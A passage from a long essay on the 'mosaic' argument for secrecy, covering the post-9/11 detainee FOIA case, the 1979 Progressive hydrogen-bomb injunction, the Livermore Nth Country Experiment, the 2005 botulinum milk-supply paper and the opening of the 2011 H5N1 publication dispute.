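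Tatel also doubted that the pieces would form an accurate picture. The government had questioned many more people than it had detained. If it had detained two people in Detroit and questioned a thousand in Chicago, he wrote, a list of detainees would point terrorists to the wrong city. He found no justification for withholding release dates, which together with arrest dates would show how long the government had held people. The department had itself announced the names of several detainees, and only its lawyers, not its officials, had tried to explain why those cases were different. Tatel would have sent the case back so that the department could justify its refusal for each detainee or reasonably defined category of detainees.

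His remedy has a drawback that he did not discuss. If the department had released the names of everyone it had cleared and withheld the rest, someone who had told his friends about his arrest but was not on the list would stand out as still of interest to investigators, though the department had not named him. In a 2004 case that the Department of Justice cites, an appeals court similarly held that an agency has to refuse uniformly when a pattern of answers would reveal a secret. This is a good reason to choose categories carefully, but it hardly applies to release dates for a group as a whole.

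The groups asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The Department of Justice opposed the request in its *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2003), and the Court declined it in January 2004.

### Why the claims are hard to test

In a critique published the following year, Pozen considered the mosaic theory "essentially valid" but objected to how agencies applied it. Few people outside the field had noticed the theory before 2001. Agencies asserted it more aggressively after that, and Pozen argued that their claims were unfalsifiable, conflicted with FOIA's text and purpose, and invited abuse. He urged judges to examine them more closely, although precedent was against him.

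The cases show how the claim that releasing an item would be harmful becomes impossible to falsify. If the requester says that the item looks trivial, the agency can answer that it looks trivial only to the uninformed. If the item is already public, the agency can say that official confirmation would add certainty. If the agency has released similar items itself, it can say that it may have been sending a message. On the Third Circuit's reasoning, even missing evidence is a clue. Any of these answers may be true in a given case, but an agency that can always use one of them never has to accept that an item is harmless.

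A mosaic claim that nobody can test may still be true. But sound claims and careless ones look the same on paper, so a judge who defers to the sound ones has little reason not to defer to the careless ones too.

Jaffer found the theory controversial when governments use it not just to describe how facts combine but to justify withholding records, silencing people, or collecting citizens' private information. Haynsworth wrote his sentence in a case about silencing a former official, and judges later used it to justify withholding records. The government has to show that the particular facts would combine, that harm would probably follow, and that preventing the harm matters more than what the public would lose.

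Citizens have also used the argument against the government. They reason that the NSA can learn about a person's life by combining scattered facts about their telephone calls, just as al-Qaeda could learn about an investigation by combining scattered facts about it. Just Security describes how Judge Richard Leon applied this reasoning when he considered the agency's bulk collection of call records.

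### The government's reply

Officials have two answers to the demand for proof. The first, which the Supreme Court accepted in *Sims*, is that the agency knows the context around a record that judges see in isolation. The second is that explaining a mosaic would reveal what its pieces show together. An affidavit saying "this date, together with these three reports, identifies our informant" would show an adversary how to identify the informant.

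Both answers have some force. A forecast of harm is never certain, and the D.C. Circuit held in 1980 that requiring an agency to show actual harm would be judicial "overstepping". But *Freedom of Information Act in Post-9/11 World* (2003), a law-journal article about the detainee case, defended greater deference only if the government made some showing of its own.

An agency can also give its explanation to the judge alone, as Tatel pointed out. This form of managed access is imperfect, because nobody present argues for the requester and the judge still depends on the agency for the surrounding facts. But it does remove the objection that an explanation would inevitably inform the enemy.

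The detainee ruling suggests that officials often exaggerate the danger of explaining their mosaic arguments. In his published opinion, Sentelle described the readers he feared, what they already knew, what they would infer and what they would do about it, without identifying any secret detainees. An agency can usually describe how an inference works without supplying the facts that complete it.

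### What a testable claim would state

One can infer from these disputes what an agency would have to say before a judge, or anyone else, could find its claim wrong. The table lists the detainee claim as the majority accepted it, alongside the gaps that Tatel identified or that his reasoning implies.

| Element | The claim that the majority accepted | What remained unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Item withheld | All the requested details about the detainees | Which details, about which detainees |
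| Reader | Al-Qaeda and other terrorist groups | Nothing important |
| Outside facts | The groups' knowledge of their own members | What they knew about people who were strangers to them |
| Inference | Whom investigators had found, and where they were looking | How arrests alone would show this when most people were only questioned |
| Harm | Evasion, intimidation and false evidence | Why the names already announced had not caused it |
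| Likelihood | A reasonable expectation | Why the harm was likely for innocent detainees |

The department identified a reader, an inference and a harm, so its claim was stronger than its critics might suggest. The worst gap was in the first row, where the department claimed that every item was dangerous and so never had to show the danger of any particular item.

The claim also needs to include how much the item adds to the public baseline and what finding would count against it. A 2017 case about State Department records, which the Department of Justice also cites, shows that an agency can supply both. The State Department argued that a knowledgeable reader could predict which country belonged in a gap in an alphabetical list of countries.

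Suppose, as an invented example, that a list reads "Chad, [deleted], China" and covers only members of the United Nations. Before seeing it, a reader who knew nothing else could pick the missing country from 191 candidates. Only Chile falls between the two names, so the gap reveals it completely. If the list reads "France, [deleted], Japan", there are 23 candidates. The contribution of the list is

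gain = P(fact | item and public facts) − P(fact | public facts alone),

where P is the probability that the reader identifies the country. If the reader guesses at random among the remaining candidates, the gain is about 0.99 for Chile and about 0.04 for the other gap. If newspapers have already reported Chile's involvement, the gain is close to 0, apart from whatever official confirmation is worth.

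A judge can check this claim in an atlas. An agency could also show the list to a few people who know the subject. If they can't name the right country, the claim is probably wrong. Most mosaics involve less clear-cut facts, and the probabilities will be rough, but an official who has to estimate the gain must at least decide which outside facts matter.

An AI developer that leaves a detail out of a system card because it might combine with something published elsewhere is making the same kind of claim as an agency using the mosaic argument. FOIA covers only federal agencies, so nobody can use it to make the developer explain the omission. The developer could still publish which reader it is worried about, what type of inference that reader might draw, and what harm could result.

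### What courts have asked for since 2020

In 2016 Congress amended FOIA so that an agency must reasonably foresee harm from disclosure to withhold records under most exemptions. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit required "particularized indicia of foreseeable harm" in a press-freedom group's suit against the FBI. Later that year a district judge applied that standard to classified records in a *Washington Post* suit against the inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, and found that the agency had met it. The standard comes closer to requiring a testable claim than anything in *Sims*, because an agency can't meet it by saying that small facts sometimes combine.

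Judges have also kept using the older language. A district court repeated the "bits and pieces" passage from *Sims* in 2020, and the Second Circuit compared intelligence details to jigsaw pieces in 2022. In another 2021 case, the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument that the CIA must show disclosure would necessarily do harm in every plausible circumstance. That standard was extreme, so its rejection does not show whether judges would accept a milder one. As the Department of Justice describes them, none of these rulings required an agency to identify the outside facts that would complete the mosaic.

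Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, assessed whether the sworn declarations that agencies had filed to defend withholding classified records were adequate. Courts upheld the government's claims 76.2% of the time even when its submissions were substandard, and the quality of the declarations had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. This suggests that an agency gains little in court by explaining itself well. The study covers the whole exemption for classified records, of which mosaic claims are only a part. The 76.2% figure also does not show that judges got three-quarters of these cases wrong, because a record may deserve protection even if an official has defended it badly.

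Perlin also describes a dispute that began in 1981, when the *Washington Post* requested records about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Tehran. The dispute grew to 2,000 documents. Seven years into the lawsuit, a court-appointed expert reviewed a sample and questioned several of the refusals. The Defense Department then released many of the documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report that its filings had not identified as a news story.

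She proposed that agencies state in their declarations the probability that a disclosure would damage national security. An official who had to write "2%" might reconsider the refusal, and a judge would have a more definite claim to question than "could". But the percentage would be no easier to check unless the official also named the outside facts it depended on.

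## The 1979 hydrogen bomb article in The Progressive

The freedom-of-information lawsuits concerned the government's own files, but in March 1979 it went to court over an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had no part in its weapons programme. Morland had trained as an Air Force pilot and wrote about energy and nuclear weapons. On assignment for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, he read unclassified literature, toured weapons installations and interviewed people who knew the subject. He finished the article, which explained how a hydrogen bomb works, by the end of February. He and the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy gave no protection and kept citizens out of a debate about nuclear policy.

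According to the findings of Judge Robert Warren (1979) in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy on 27 February and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials decided that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite that portion so that the rest could be published. The magazine refused and said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on 8 March, Warren issued a temporary order the next day, and on 26 March he replaced it with a preliminary injunction. As far as Warren knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

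The magazine's request had put the department in a difficult position, because if the department objected only to the passages that held real secrets, the editors would learn which passages were right. So would anyone who later compared the original with a cleared version.

### Secret from birth

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" means all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, or its use to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or removed them from the category. The definition covers information regardless of who produced it or whether an official has ever seen it, so a private person's idea about bomb design is secret as soon as it exists. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret" or "born classified". The Act makes it a crime to communicate such data with reason to believe that they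 will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and it lets the government ask a court for an injunction.

*'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) quotes the government's explanation that even if some of the article was Morland's original work, its status would not change, because Congress wanted to stop sensitive information from getting out before officials could assess it.

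The order that contains section 1.7(e) could not have applied to Morland's article, because the government neither owned nor controlled it. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his blog Restricted Data (2015) that nuclear information is the only kind of national defence information that is secret from birth, and that this rule conflicts directly with the First Amendment when the government applies it to private citizens. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that the rule could even cover a chatbot's answer synthesised from public sources.

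Under the doctrine, the government also did not have to argue over whether a compilation can be secret when its parts are not, a question on which Quist and the Defense Department disagree. The Act covers combinations of facts as well as single facts. The government needed the mosaic argument only to answer the objection that the secret was already public.

Goodale, a lawyer and an executive of the company that publishes the *New York Times*, raised two objections. The first was that the Act forbids people to "communicate" restricted data but does not mention publishing, and in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 a court had refused to read the same word in the Espionage Act as covering newspapers. Warren disagreed and held that the Act's wording included publication in a magazine. Goodale's second objection was that every invention combines facts in the public domain, so if the government could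 claim a combination because nobody had published it before, it would own every new idea about atomic weapons. This is a strong argument against the breadth of the law, but it does not support the claim that Morland's article was harmless, since an invention made from known parts can still be very useful.

The department later limited its own power to classify privately generated data. Under a 2013 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the secretary or deputy secretary had to make the decision personally and in writing, and the department had to publish a notice of it.

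### The argument over what was public

The magazine maintained that any diligent person could find all the information in the article on their own, and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government conceded that some of it was public but said that the article contained a core of information nobody had published. It argued that the danger lay in explaining certain concepts together for the first time, even if particular facts had been disclosed before.

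Experts on both sides gave sworn statements. In extracts that the magazine printed as *The United States vs. The Progressive*, one expert wrote that everything in the article appeared to be derivable from well-known physical principles. Another wrote that the public material did not compel anyone to derive everything in the article. Both statements can be true, because a conclusion can follow from published facts even if most readers never draw it.

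Warren decided that the article contained concepts he could not find in public sources, including one that was missing from the public literature altogether. He also gave weight to the "human skills and expertise" that went into it, because Morland had to recognise what was relevant, ask the right questions and guess correctly. He compared this to the physicist G. I. Taylor's estimate of the force of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph that gave other readers no such information. Quist later treated expert selection as something that can make a compilation secret, and Warren's reasoning is close to that. But because Warren also relied on the missing concept, the case does not establish that a court would suppress an article made entirely of published facts.

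The judge first wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but that it "could" help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and develop the weapon faster. In his formal findings, he wrote that publication "will" cause damage, without giving further evidence for the stronger verb. This mattered because one of the Pentagon Papers opinions had allowed such an injunction only for damage that would surely follow. One of his main findings, on how comprehensive and accurate the article was, also repeats a sentence from a sworn statement on the government's side almost word for word.

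Warren relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe its rights, which could be corrected later, while wrongly ruling against the government might help to bring about a nuclear war. By this reasoning, the government wins whenever the feared disaster is large enough, however unlikely it is. The injunction could prevent only the additional danger from this article, and only until somebody else published the same information.

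In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. It had learned that the government had declassified two weapons reports by mistake and that both had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. Both sides agreed that one of them contained everything the government called the essential secret. Warren refused in an opinion that month. He relied on an appeals court ruling, from the later litigation over Victor Marchetti's book, that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure, and he decided that a mistaken release did not count. He also dismissed recent press articles, which the government called a "literature of speculation", because he considered mentioning many ideas that may or may not matter different from specifying the ones that do.

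The point about the press articles is sound, but the ruling on the library is harder to defend as a judgement about danger. Warren admitted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read the reports. The public baseline concerns what an adversary could have read, which is different from what a court calls public.

### Two physicists disagree about the reader

Two physicists argued privately about the case while it was going on. Hans Bethe, who worked on the wartime bomb, had supported the government with a sworn statement that Warren called impressive. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought the secret was already out and sent Bethe eight documents to prove it. Their letters, which appear in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (Morland 2002), contain a better analysis of the mosaic than Warren's opinions do.

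Kidder saw that they disagreed about how likely somebody was to collect the published articles in one place and what that person could deduce from them together, not about what each article said. Both depended on who was collecting. Kidder imagined a team set up by a foreign government that already had the scientists to build a simpler nuclear weapon. Such a team would search the literature systematically, and he saw no chance that it would miss the articles or fail to understand them together.

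Bethe had assumed a less organised reader, writing that the most creative scientists do not read much and that somebody would have to be very astute to connect two of the articles. Kidder replied that the government was contradicting itself, because no country would assign the search to amateurs if the secret was as vital as three cabinet members had sworn.

Their disagreement can be put in numbers. If Morland's article would certainly tell the reader the secret, what it adds for that reader is

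gain = 1 − P(collects the sources) × P(deduces the secret | has collected them).

Kidder set the probabilities of collecting and deducing at 1, so the gain was 0. If Bethe had set them at 0.5 and 0.4 (invented figures), the reader would have had a 0.2 probability of finding the secret alone, and the gain would be 0.8, even though the published record was the same.

France had taken about ten years to get from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, which also suggested to Bethe that the idea was hard to find. Kidder answered that the delay might have had other technical or political causes. Bethe also feared that the article would interest governments that had not considered the weapon, which is Bostrom's attention hazard. Kidder thought the lawsuit had done more to attract that interest. The government's own unclassified statements had confirmed the article, and the publicity had made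 it widely known that a man with only an undergraduate degree in economics had found the secret.

Bethe agreed that any publicity was an incentive but asked whether the government should therefore let people publish any military secret. In his last note, undated and handwritten, he wrote that Kidder was right about two of the documents. Kidder thought Bethe had conceded the whole case. Bethe may have conceded less, because Kidder's previous letter had made narrow points about each of the two documents, and Bethe still disagreed with him about France.

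### How the case ended

The magazine's appeal moved slowly. The U.S. Supreme Court (1979) recorded that on 21 June a judge of the Seventh Circuit appeals court had partly refused to speed up the case, leaving the hearing for September. Knoll's account from that November, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, says that three judges heard the arguments on 13 September and that everyone expected a decision within weeks.

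The appeals court never ruled on the case. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had written a long letter to a senator about it that included his own description of the bomb. The government got a court order against a student newspaper at Berkeley that planned to print the letter, but on 16 September another paper, the *Press Connection* of Madison, published it in full. Robert Gillette, who reported on the letter for a newspaper syndicate, judged that it appeared to go far beyond any earlier public disclosure. On 17 September the Justice Department announced that it would drop its cases against *The Progressive* and the Berkeley paper, since the injunctions no longer protected anything.

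*The Progressive*'s lawyers tried to keep the case going, arguing that the government could seek an injunction against someone else and again withdraw before a higher court ruled. Knoll believed that officials had been looking for a reason to drop the case because they were about to lose, which is plausible but impossible to check. On 28 September the appeals court cancelled the injunction, and the magazine ran Morland's article in its November issue. The formal entry of 1 October, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), records only that the case was dismissed. So no appeals court decided in this case whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional when applied to a private writer.

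In 2015 the Department of Energy objected to parts of a history of the hydrogen bomb by Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the bomb. *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (Federation of American Scientists, 2015) reports that the department asked for extensive changes but did not try to compel them or block the book. Unlike Morland, Ford had held a clearance and signed agreements. This gave the government a stronger claim against him, but it still chose not to sue.

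### The Nth Country Experiment

Kidder's imaginary team had a real predecessor at his own laboratory. In the spring of 1964, Livermore asked newly trained physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only open literature, to find out how far an unnamed "Nth" country could get without access to secrets. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, the laboratory began with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

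Dobson and Selden had computer support but no classified information. The laboratory expected them to take a year, but they took about three, working part-time, and finished in the spring of 1967. They then briefed officials around the country before anyone told them whether their design would have worked. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, finally said that it would have, and a State Department announcement called it workable. The Energy Department has withheld the detailed conclusions about the design's practicability, so outsiders cannot examine the basis for that judgment.

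The organisers let the physicists communicate with the committee that oversaw them only in writing, since "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might have told them when they were on the right track. Morland talked to experts face to face and could watch how they reacted, so his article is weaker evidence of what printed sources alone can reveal. Government lawyers suspected that laboratory scientists had helped the amateurs. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a 1979 press report, quotes the reply that Morland and others could have made the same mistakes because they used the same public materials.

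The laboratory treated its physicists' work as secret from the moment they produced it. Their success and their use of only unclassified sources were not classified, but every other detail was. Nearly sixty years later, the department's reviewers still withheld the titles of the publications the physicists had selected, although each publication was public.

When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not, and he placed these three in the top quartile of Americans with physics doctorates. They also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb could be built. The experiment supports Kidder's claim that a competent team can find and connect scattered facts, at least for the simpler kind of weapon involved. But one hand-picked group's success is little evidence of how an average team would do, and it cannot establish a general probability of success.

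Morland's case makes it harder to measure a compiler's skill by credentials. Warren took the expertise behind the article as a reason to protect it, while Kidder took Morland's lack of training as a sign that others could easily do the same. According to Knoll, the government eventually said that Morland had got one of the concepts wrong. If so, he showed that an outsider could assemble most of an account, but not that he could tell which parts to trust. The Livermore physicists were better placed to check it, and checking may be the part of a compiler's skill most useful to a reader.

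### From nuclear to biological information

During the lawsuit, the Federation of American Scientists told Warren that genetic engineering might one day produce means of destruction that nobody should publish, but also raise questions that the public badly needed to discuss. It recommended that the parties settle such conflicts outside court. Warren offered them a panel of five mediators, including two senior weapons scientists and two people from the media, but they did not reach an agreement.

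Much of the nuclear experience does not transfer to biology, however. Biology has no equivalent of the born-secret rule, and the 2009 executive order, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, forbids officials to classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security. Warren did say the harm was grave enough that he would have issued the injunction without the Atomic Energy Act. A government might try the same argument against a biology paper, but it would be relying on one district judge's untested opinion.

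Kidder's reasoning also assumed a state that already employed capable scientists, whereas a biological threat claim may concern the less sophisticated readers Lewis and colleagues had in mind. A reviewer of such a claim also cannot rely on the reassurance that controls on nuclear materials provide. The National Security Archive still describes access to those materials as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, so someone with a published design still has a great deal left to do. How much remains to be done after a biological publication depends on the actor and the agent, and a reviewer has to consider each separately.

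Secrecy also does more harm in biology. Warren saw no reason why citizens needed technical details about the hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy, and few of them had any other use for such details, whereas doctors and vaccine researchers work with the same knowledge that a biological attacker might want. Livermore could also ask colleagues who built nuclear weapons to judge its physicists' design. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, so a reviewer trying to judge whether a set of biological papers is dangerous in combination has no comparable group to ask.

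## The 2005 paper on botulinum toxin in the milk supply

In May 2005 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) not to publish a paper it had already accepted. In the paper, Lawrence Wein, a professor at Stanford University's business school, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, presented a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin, a nerve poison. They used the model to estimate how many people the attack would harm and which precautions could prevent it.

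Wein and Liu filled all four specification fields: an actor (though "terrorists" covers a great many people), an agent, a point of attack and a casualty estimate. They also showed how the estimate followed from the other three, which most people who make threat claims do not do. Their paper is therefore the closest precedent for a claim about AI and biological weapons that is detailed enough to check.

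HHS had much less power over the paper than the Department of Energy had over Morland's article. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2003) explained that federal policy was to restrict fundamental research by classifying it. Officials had not classified Wein and Liu's work, and biology has no born-secret rule, so HHS could only ask that the paper not be published.

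### What journal editors had agreed in 2003

PNAS already had a procedure for papers that raised security concerns. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, some authors asked the American Society for Microbiology, which published 11 journals, to let them withhold critical information from their articles. The society asked the National Academy of Sciences to hold a meeting, and the Academy ran a workshop on 9 January 2003. A smaller group of editors, scientists and officials met the next day.

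The group produced the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). Its 32 signatories included the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*, an official from the White House science office, and Eckard Wimmer, whose laboratory had recently made poliovirus artificially. *PNAS* printed the statement under a more defiant title, *Uncensored exchange of scientific results* (Journal Editors and Authors Group, 2003).

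The signatories insisted that journals publish enough detail for other scientists to reproduce a result. They also committed to dealing responsibly with security issues in submitted papers and called on journals to design suitable reviews. They said a paper "should be modified, or not be published" if an editor concluded that the potential harm of publication outweighed the potential benefit to society. Nearly all of them believed that some information was too dangerous to print, but they could not yet "capture it with lists or definitions".

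They described editors as reviewing papers and did not tell them to consider combinations. An editor could read "potential harm of publication" broadly enough to include the harm a paper might do in combination with others, but nobody had asked editors to check what other journals had published. According to *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?*, the American oversight measures of those years were generally "directed at discrete instances of research".

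Critics found the statement too vague even for single papers. The microbiologist Falkow made this complaint in PNAS itself a few months after the statement appeared, in *“Statement on scientific publication and security” fails to provide necessary guidelines* (2003). In one early two-month period, the journal's staff flagged 20 papers, less than 1% of submissions, and its editorial board let all of them through unchanged. This did not settle the matter, because either the flagged papers were harmless or the standard was too loose to stop a dangerous one.

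The statement did not address combinations of facts, but this need not have mattered for the milk paper, because Wein and Liu had combined the facts themselves. Their manuscript compiled the facts and added a model, so a reviewer could see the facts and the links between them without looking elsewhere.

### The request and the delay

Wein told CBS News (*Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*) that in the autumn of 2004 he had discussed the work with officials from HHS, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security, and with the dairy industry. Stuart Nightingale, an emergency-preparedness official at HHS, then asked to see the paper. Wein sent it, heard nothing back, and assumed there was no problem.

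PNAS approved the paper on 20 April 2005, according to *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (Alberts, 2005), the editorial that eventually accompanied it. Bruce Alberts was president of the National Academy of Sciences, which publishes the journal. On 25 May the journal advertised the paper to reporters and gave them an advance draft, planning to publish it online on 30 May.

Stewart Simonson, the assistant secretary for public health emergency preparedness at HHS, said he learned of the PNAS paper the following evening. According to a news report in *Science* (Cohen 2005), Simonson wrote to Alberts on the morning of 27 May asking PNAS not to publish, and later that day the journal told reporters it had delayed the paper. "There wasn't anything coercive," Simonson said. But the *New York Times* had already accepted an opinion piece by Wein that described the study in some detail, and published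 it on 30 May.

Academy and government officials then met to discuss the paper. PNAS published it on 28 June, four weeks late, and Alberts said the journal was printing it "as originally accepted", according to McCook's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*. HHS still disagreed. Wein thought the journal had been right to pause and listen.

### Why officials wanted to stop it

Simonson called the paper a "road map for terrorists". He accepted that botulinum toxin was already widely discussed as a weapon, but told *Science* that he objected to "the granularity of the detail". He thought Wein and Liu had said too much about where the milk supply might be vulnerable.

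This position is sensible even if every fact in the paper was public. Someone who collects the same facts still has to decide which to trust and how they fit together. Wein and Liu had done that work, and peer reviewers had checked it. Lewis and colleagues argue that information is especially hazardous when it can substitute for another resource that an attacker lacks, and a finished analysis can partly replace an analyst. The analysis is also a selection of facts by experts, and Quist thought such a selection could be secret even when its sources were not.

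Officials could also argue that the people best placed to fix the weakness were few and easy to identify. Wein had already briefed several of them. If federal agencies and dairy companies could act on a private copy, publishing the paper would mainly inform everyone else.

Finally, Bill Hall, an HHS spokesman, said that the consequences of a mistake could be dire and that his department, not the Academy, would have to deal with them. Like Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" in the hydrogen bomb case, his argument rests only on how bad the worst outcome would be. It would also need an estimate of how much more likely publication made an attack, and the officials quoted in the press did not offer one.

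HHS had a draft of the paper for months and raised no objection. This is also weak evidence against the department's position, since someone there might have spoken up if the analysis was obviously a guide for terrorists. But it may be more likely that the draft never reached anyone who would have objected.

### Why the Academy published

Alberts's main defence was that anyone with access to the web could immediately find all the critical information in the article that a terrorist might use. The idea of contaminating milk also predated the paper. *Censoring science won't make us any safer*, an opinion piece that June from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, noted that the Irish Republican Army had reportedly considered contaminating soldiers' milk in 1920.

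He also gave two reasons why publication could make the country safer, in passages that Reason's *Bioterrorism* reprinted at length. One was that science advances "through the combination of knowledge in unexpected ways", so scientists whom nobody could have picked in advance might find better methods of detecting the toxin. Here the mosaic effect helps defenders, and an agency that circulates a paper only to people it already knows will miss any stranger who has the missing knowledge.

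Alberts also argued that if only government contractors did such calculations in secret, the government could greatly overestimate or underestimate a danger, and many people who needed a warning would not get one. The criticism of Wein and Liu's work illustrates the point. Secrecy News (2005), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, reported that some scientists who had reviewed the paper wanted colleagues to rebut it instead of censoring it, because they thought it rested on alarmist and unsupported assumptions. Two independent scientists, Milton Leitenberg and George Smith, had already written what Secrecy News called a "stinging rebuttal" to Wein's newspaper article. They could not have done so if he had told the public only that milk was vulnerable.

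Wein wanted to publish an estimate of the harm because he wanted the industry to spend money. He told Check (2005), in *Bioterror paper gets online*, that neither the food industry nor the government had noticeably shifted from thinking about food safety to thinking about deliberate attack, and that publishing vulnerabilities lets the public press policymakers who delay. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) quoted him asking whether removing the threat was worth an extra cent on a half-gallon of milk. Answering that question requires some estimate of the harm, and people shouldn't trust the estimate unless they can see how he made it.

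The Academy's best argument against sharing the paper only privately with federal officials is that many of the food-protection guidelines were voluntary, so officials could not simply order companies to comply. Alberts wanted state governments and the public to know about the danger so that they could help. Wein had already contacted the department privately, and by his account it never responded.

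### What the synthesis added

The Academy's claim that the paper gave terrorists no new information is hard to reconcile with its decision to publish the paper as original research. The inputs may all have been public, but Wein and Liu's model connecting them was new, and so were its results.

Alberts could reply that the new part was useful only to defenders. That is plausible for the casualty estimate alone, since it does not tell an attacker what to do. It is less plausible for the model, because a calculation that shows which precautions would save the most people also shows which missing precautions leave the most people exposed. Alberts's test, as he reported it, was whether a terrorist could find the information elsewhere. A reviewer could confirm that every input was available elsewhere without considering whether anyone had combined them before.

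How much the model mattered depends on who read it. A capable group could have done its own analysis from the same sources, so the paper would have saved it some time. A group with little ability would still have needed what a paper cannot supply. The officials' case is strongest for people in between, who could have carried out an attack but not worked out the plan. Officials did not describe such a group in the remarks that reporters quoted, and the Academy did not argue that none existed.

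The dispute also concerned whether an attacker would learn anything, which leaves out whether anyone would be more inclined to try. The risk can be written as

risk = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

If Alberts was right that attackers learned nothing from the paper, it did not raise their probability of success, but publicity could still have raised the probability of an attempt. As an invented example, if the probability of an attempt is 0.001 and the probability of success is 0.05, the risk is 0.00005. If publicity doubles the probability of an attempt, the risk doubles to 0.0001. If the same publicity also persuades the industry to take precautions that cut the probability of success to 0.02, the risk falls to 0.00004, below its original level. In this example, publication makes the public safer only if it cuts an attacker's chance of success by more than half.

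The department's request added to the publicity. Simonson recognised that the dispute would probably draw more attention to the paper, but said that asking "struck us as the right thing to do". Lewis and colleagues warn that a public argument over whether to release something shows attackers which approaches experts fear. By 27 May reporters had the draft and a newspaper article was on its way. A request in the autumn, when Wein first showed officials his work, would have drawn much less attention.

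### A correction, and little evidence of effects

At the meeting, the Academy learned that the industry had improved its practices since the 2001 attacks, and Alberts wrote that the country might therefore be safer than the paper's estimate implied. Wein agreed that the estimated toll might need lowering. PNAS did not change the estimate in the article, so readers had to find the correction in the editorial.

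That outcome complicates both sides' arguments. Alberts had praised open criticism as the way to make an analysis reliable, yet this correction came from a private meeting prompted by the department's objection. The outcome also gives HHS little support, because if officials knew that the model's assumptions were out of date, they or the industry could have told Wein when he consulted them. The correction doesn't show that the paper was harmless, since Wein and Liu could have correctly identified where the defences were weak even if they were wrong about the number of casualties.

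The industry made its improvements before the paper came out, so they are not evidence that publishing it worked. Judging by the Progressive Grocer headline *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry*, the trade responded by reassuring customers. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether Wein and Liu's paper led dairies to change their practices, or a report that anyone used it to plan an attack.

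The lack of any reported misuse is weak evidence about who was right. If the yearly probability of an attack had been one in a thousand and publication had doubled it, the chance of seeing no attack in the 21 years since would have fallen only from about 98% to about 96%.

Alberts suggested that the government's new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which first met two days after the paper appeared, use the episode as a case study. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, was blunter. PNAS had followed the special review process it promised in 2003, and she thought the dispute showed that the editors' statement was "not sufficient" and that journals needed real guidelines. The statement also allowed editors to publish a modified paper, but whether removing details can work did not become a central question until the bird flu dispute of 2011–2012.

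Journals still decide such cases one at a time. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a workshop at which Valda Vinson of *Science* said that editors consult several experts in borderline cases and "don't really have a good general solution". Sara Del Valle, who works on disease models at Los Alamos, proposed that anyone sharing a model ask whether it could "inform or inspire malicious actors". The Academy's 2005 defence of the milk paper dealt mainly with whether it could inform them.

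## The 2011–2012 dispute over publishing bird flu experiments

The editors who signed the 2003 statement on security had accepted that a journal might publish a paper in modified form. In December 2011 the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to do this, on the advice of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which had first met two days after the milk paper appeared. The board had never recommended this before. In 2005 it had reviewed manuscripts on the 1918 influenza virus and concluded that the journals should publish them openly.

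The two new papers were about how H5N1, a bird flu virus, might spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo had submitted the other to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had funded both. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of those with known infections had died.

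Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who served on the board, writes in *H5N1* (2014) that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which asked the board for advice. The board had to assess how others might misuse the research, weigh the risks and benefits of communicating it, and recommend how much the journals should print. It could not block publication.

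The members met in private and spent hundreds of hours on the question. On 20 December they announced their unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but not the "methodological and other details that could enable replication" by people who wanted to do harm. A month later NIH (2012) gave the same reason for opposing full publication. The board thought the conclusions worth publishing because they were relevant to how seriously governments should take the threat of a pandemic. It also considered laboratory accidents, but according to the review *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* they were at first a secondary concern.

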